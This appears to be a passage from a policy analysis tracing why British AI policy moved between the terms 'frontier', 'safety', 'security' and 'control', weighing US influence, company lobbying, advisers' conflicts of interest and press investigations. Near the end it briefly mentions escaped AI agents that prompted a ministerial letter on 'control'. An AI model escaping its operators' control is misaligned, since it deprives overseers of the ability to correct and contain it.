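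Rachovitsa also points out that AISI's public materials now use the term "societal resilience" instead of "societal impacts". That example is weaker, because Matt Clifford had already recommended research on "societal resilience" in the plan that ministers published a week before Trump took office. Britain and the United States later provided stronger evidence when they jointly proposed renaming the international network of safety institutes, a change the other members at first refused.

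American policy explains the other changes less well. In 2021 an American commission led by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, advised caution about regulating AI, but British ministers talked about Brexit. In September 2023 they defined "frontier AI", before Biden issued his order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI at the end of October. The two governments then announced AI safety institutes in the same week, which suggests coordination as much as imitation.

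If Britain had dropped "AI safety" only to please American officials, we would expect it to have avoided the phrase for as long as they disliked it. Burnham used it freely in November 2026, but by then the American position had become less clear. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) had reported in May that the Trump administration was considering model-vetting rules with some similarities to AISI's approach, so the Americans may have been learning from Britain.

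### Companies and researchers in 2023

Shortly before the Bletchley summit, Jack Stilgoe wrote that the government had "let the AI industry set the agenda", citing OpenAI's supposed invention of the term "frontier AI". In a reply also reported by Making Science Public, the AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh asked for a source and said that the first proper definition he could find came mostly from people outside OpenAI. An article in The Conversation described a related concern, that scientists, entrepreneurs and policymakers preoccupied with existential risk would dominate the summit.

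Stilgoe was more positive once the summit had begun. PoliticsHome's *AI Safety Summit Lauded As "Success" But MPs Question What's Next* reports that Stilgoe was "pleasantly surprised" by the range of people and issues, and thought that British policymakers had "listened to a lot of the concerns". The Oxford Scientist's *The UK AI Safety Summit brings consensus on risks* quotes a similar comment about the declaration. These remarks are about how the summit turned out, not who had set its original agenda.

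The companies had access to the government. By Dunn's account, Henry de Zoete, a Downing Street adviser, heard that OpenAI and Anthropic executives had told the White House they did not fully understand their own models. He arranged for them to give the British government the same briefing. In early 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, played Sunak a convincing fake of the prime minister's voice.

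In May the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met Sunak to discuss existential risk, and argued that Britain could lead a summit on governing AI. Sunak announced the summit in June. The New York Times traces AISI's origins to a meeting between Sunak and the same three men. Sunak recalled that the pace of development "was surprising even to them".

The May meeting took place between April's announcement about growth and June's about safety, a change that advances in AI don't explain. This timing, together with Sunak's recollection, is the best evidence that company leaders affected policy. It isn't conclusive, because people outside the companies were giving similar warnings. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology, had just left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers. A Lords committee had also proposed a global summit five years earlier.

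The wording of the documents is clearer evidence of researchers' influence. In September 2023 officials defined "frontier AI" in words from the Centre for the Governance of AI, but in October they replaced that definition with one closer to the companies' own. Officials can, however, use a group's definition without letting that group decide the policy.

AI companies also had different aims. A former official told Dunn that Nick Clegg, then Meta's chief lobbyist, had complained about the focus on safety, saying "You're putting people off AI".

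Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI threatened human existence. In November 2024 he told Starmer's Cabinet how AI could improve the state. Simon Case, then the most senior civil servant, recalled that ministers who were finding their jobs difficult saw AI as "the way out of this problem". Hassabis briefed both governments, but they then chose quite different emphases, so what ministers wanted from AI may have mattered as much as who advised them.

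There is little sign of contact around the 2021 change. Dominic Cummings, Johnson's chief adviser, wore an OpenAI T-shirt on his first day in Downing Street in 2019, but he had left by the time ministers adopted the term "pro-innovation". Light regulation suited many companies, but Brexit had already given ministers their own reason to want it.

### Advisers who served both parties

Several people advised both Conservative and Labour governments. De Zoete, a former digital director of the Vote Leave campaign, returned to government under Labour, according to *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (Trendall, 2026). UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) covers his move to AISI. Jade Leung succeeded Clifford as Starmer's adviser, according to *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (Markson, 2025).

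| Adviser | Under the Conservatives | Under Labour | Links to AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ian Hogarth | Chair of the taskforce, then of AISI, from June 2023 | Remained chair of AISI | Early investor in Anthropic; sold the stake |
| Matt Clifford | Sunak's joint representative for the Bletchley summit; chair of ARIA | Wrote the 2025 growth plan; advised Starmer until July 2025; still chair of ARIA | Hassabis invested in his company; took a job at Anthropic in 2026 |
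| Henry de Zoete | Sunak's AI adviser | Adviser in DSIT from March 2026; director of AISI from August 2026 | Worked with Altman in Silicon Valley, according to Dunn; invested in over 100 start-ups |
| Jade Leung | Joined the taskforce in October 2023 | Starmer's AI adviser from August 2025; chief technology officer of AISI | Formerly led OpenAI's governance team |

If these advisers had determined the vocabulary, it should have stayed much the same while the same people were advising. Yet Hogarth kept his post as the term changed from "frontier" to "safety" to "security". Clifford helped to focus one summit on misuse and loss of control, then wrote a plan mainly about growth for a government that wanted it.

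De Zoete is the clearest link between two of the changes. He arranged the companies' briefing before the 2023 shift, and in November 2026 he signed the letter from AISI that Burnham read to MPs. His official biography, *Henry De Zoete*, lists no government post on AI in February 2025, when ministers chose the word "security".

Hogarth's financial interests are unusually well documented. He agreed to sell his shares in Anthropic and several other AI companies at prices fixed as of June 2023, so that he would not profit from anything that happened after his appointment, and to take no part in purchasing decisions involving companies in which he had an interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and was approaching $900 billion by May 2026. At those values, a $10,000 stake would have grown to about $2.25 million, before allowing for any new shares the company issued.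 In March 2023 Hogarth had also signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models, which was not in the interest of the companies building them. He may still have shared some of their beliefs about AI, since he had invested early in one of them.

Officials learned on 31 July 2026 that Matt Clifford planned to join Anthropic. They agreed that he could remain chair of ARIA, the research funding agency, if he kept out of decisions that might benefit the company. Chi Onwurah objected on 4 September, and he decided to resign two days later. Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) quotes him as saying he did not want the new job to become "a distraction". McDonald (2026), the science minister, told Onwurah that Clifford would stay until 6 November to allow an orderly handover, and that ARIA would agree no partnerships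 with Anthropic before then.

This conflict of interest concerned research funding in 2026, so it does not show that Anthropic influenced Clifford's work on the Bletchley summit three years earlier. The same caution applies to Sunak, who took advisory roles at Microsoft and Anthropic after leaving office.

### What the press investigations found

Days before the Bletchley summit, Byline Times published *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023), an investigation by the campaigning group The Citizens. The group found links between people around the taskforce and AI companies. Paul Christiano had worked at OpenAI until 2021, and Google had given about $10 million to Yoshua Bengio's research institute since 2016. The group also found links to effective altruism, a movement whose funders support much of the research on existential risk. Those funders had given about $2.3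 million to David Krueger, another of the researchers.

These links matter, but The Citizens mostly asked why the government had chosen each person, and did not trace any decision to the links. The group also made an important error when it wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind would get early access to models. The companies had promised that access to the taskforce.

Later investigations looked at staff and meetings. openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* revealed that the Tony Blair Institute and the Ellison Institute of Technology had sent senior staff to work in DSIT. In another investigation, openDemocracy asked whether AI companies backed by the advisory firm Hakluyt had attended a particular event, but Kyle and Hakluyt refused to say. Downing Street sources said that neither Kyle nor his advisers had met companies in the portfolio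 of Hakluyt's investment arm since the election. The refusal to answer is a good argument for fuller disclosure, but it does not explain why ministers preferred one word to another.

Funding for fellowships is even less directly connected to the choice of words. Meta paid for fellows to spend 2026 in DSIT building open-source tools, such as translation tools for national security work, according to Think Digital Partners (2025). Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on existential risk, recommended £1.88 million for ERA, which runs fellowships and a conference on the risks of advanced AI. Fellowships may influence who is qualified for government jobs years later. But Meta's fellowships were due to begin 11 months after ministers adopted "security". Although Open Philanthropy had supported ERA since 2024, ministers left loss of control out of their February 2025 press release.

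### Did the companies bring in "control"?

Critics renewed the charge of agenda-setting in September 2026, just after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for AI development to slow down (NPR, *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*, 2026). PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reported that analysts and former government evaluators thought the two companies were seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. That suspicion was reasonable, because Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to AISI for testing only days before the call for a slowdown (Ruberry, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, 2026).

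The companies were probably not the source of "control" in British documents, because Onwurah's letter to Narayan about the escaped agents came eight days before the report of the two chief executives' appeal. The companies did have some effect by November, when Burnham gave talks with them as one of his reasons for acting. His four guardrails put no legal duties on them, which suits companies that want to avoid regulation, but the power to inspect AI companies that ministers had begun to seek in October suits them much less.
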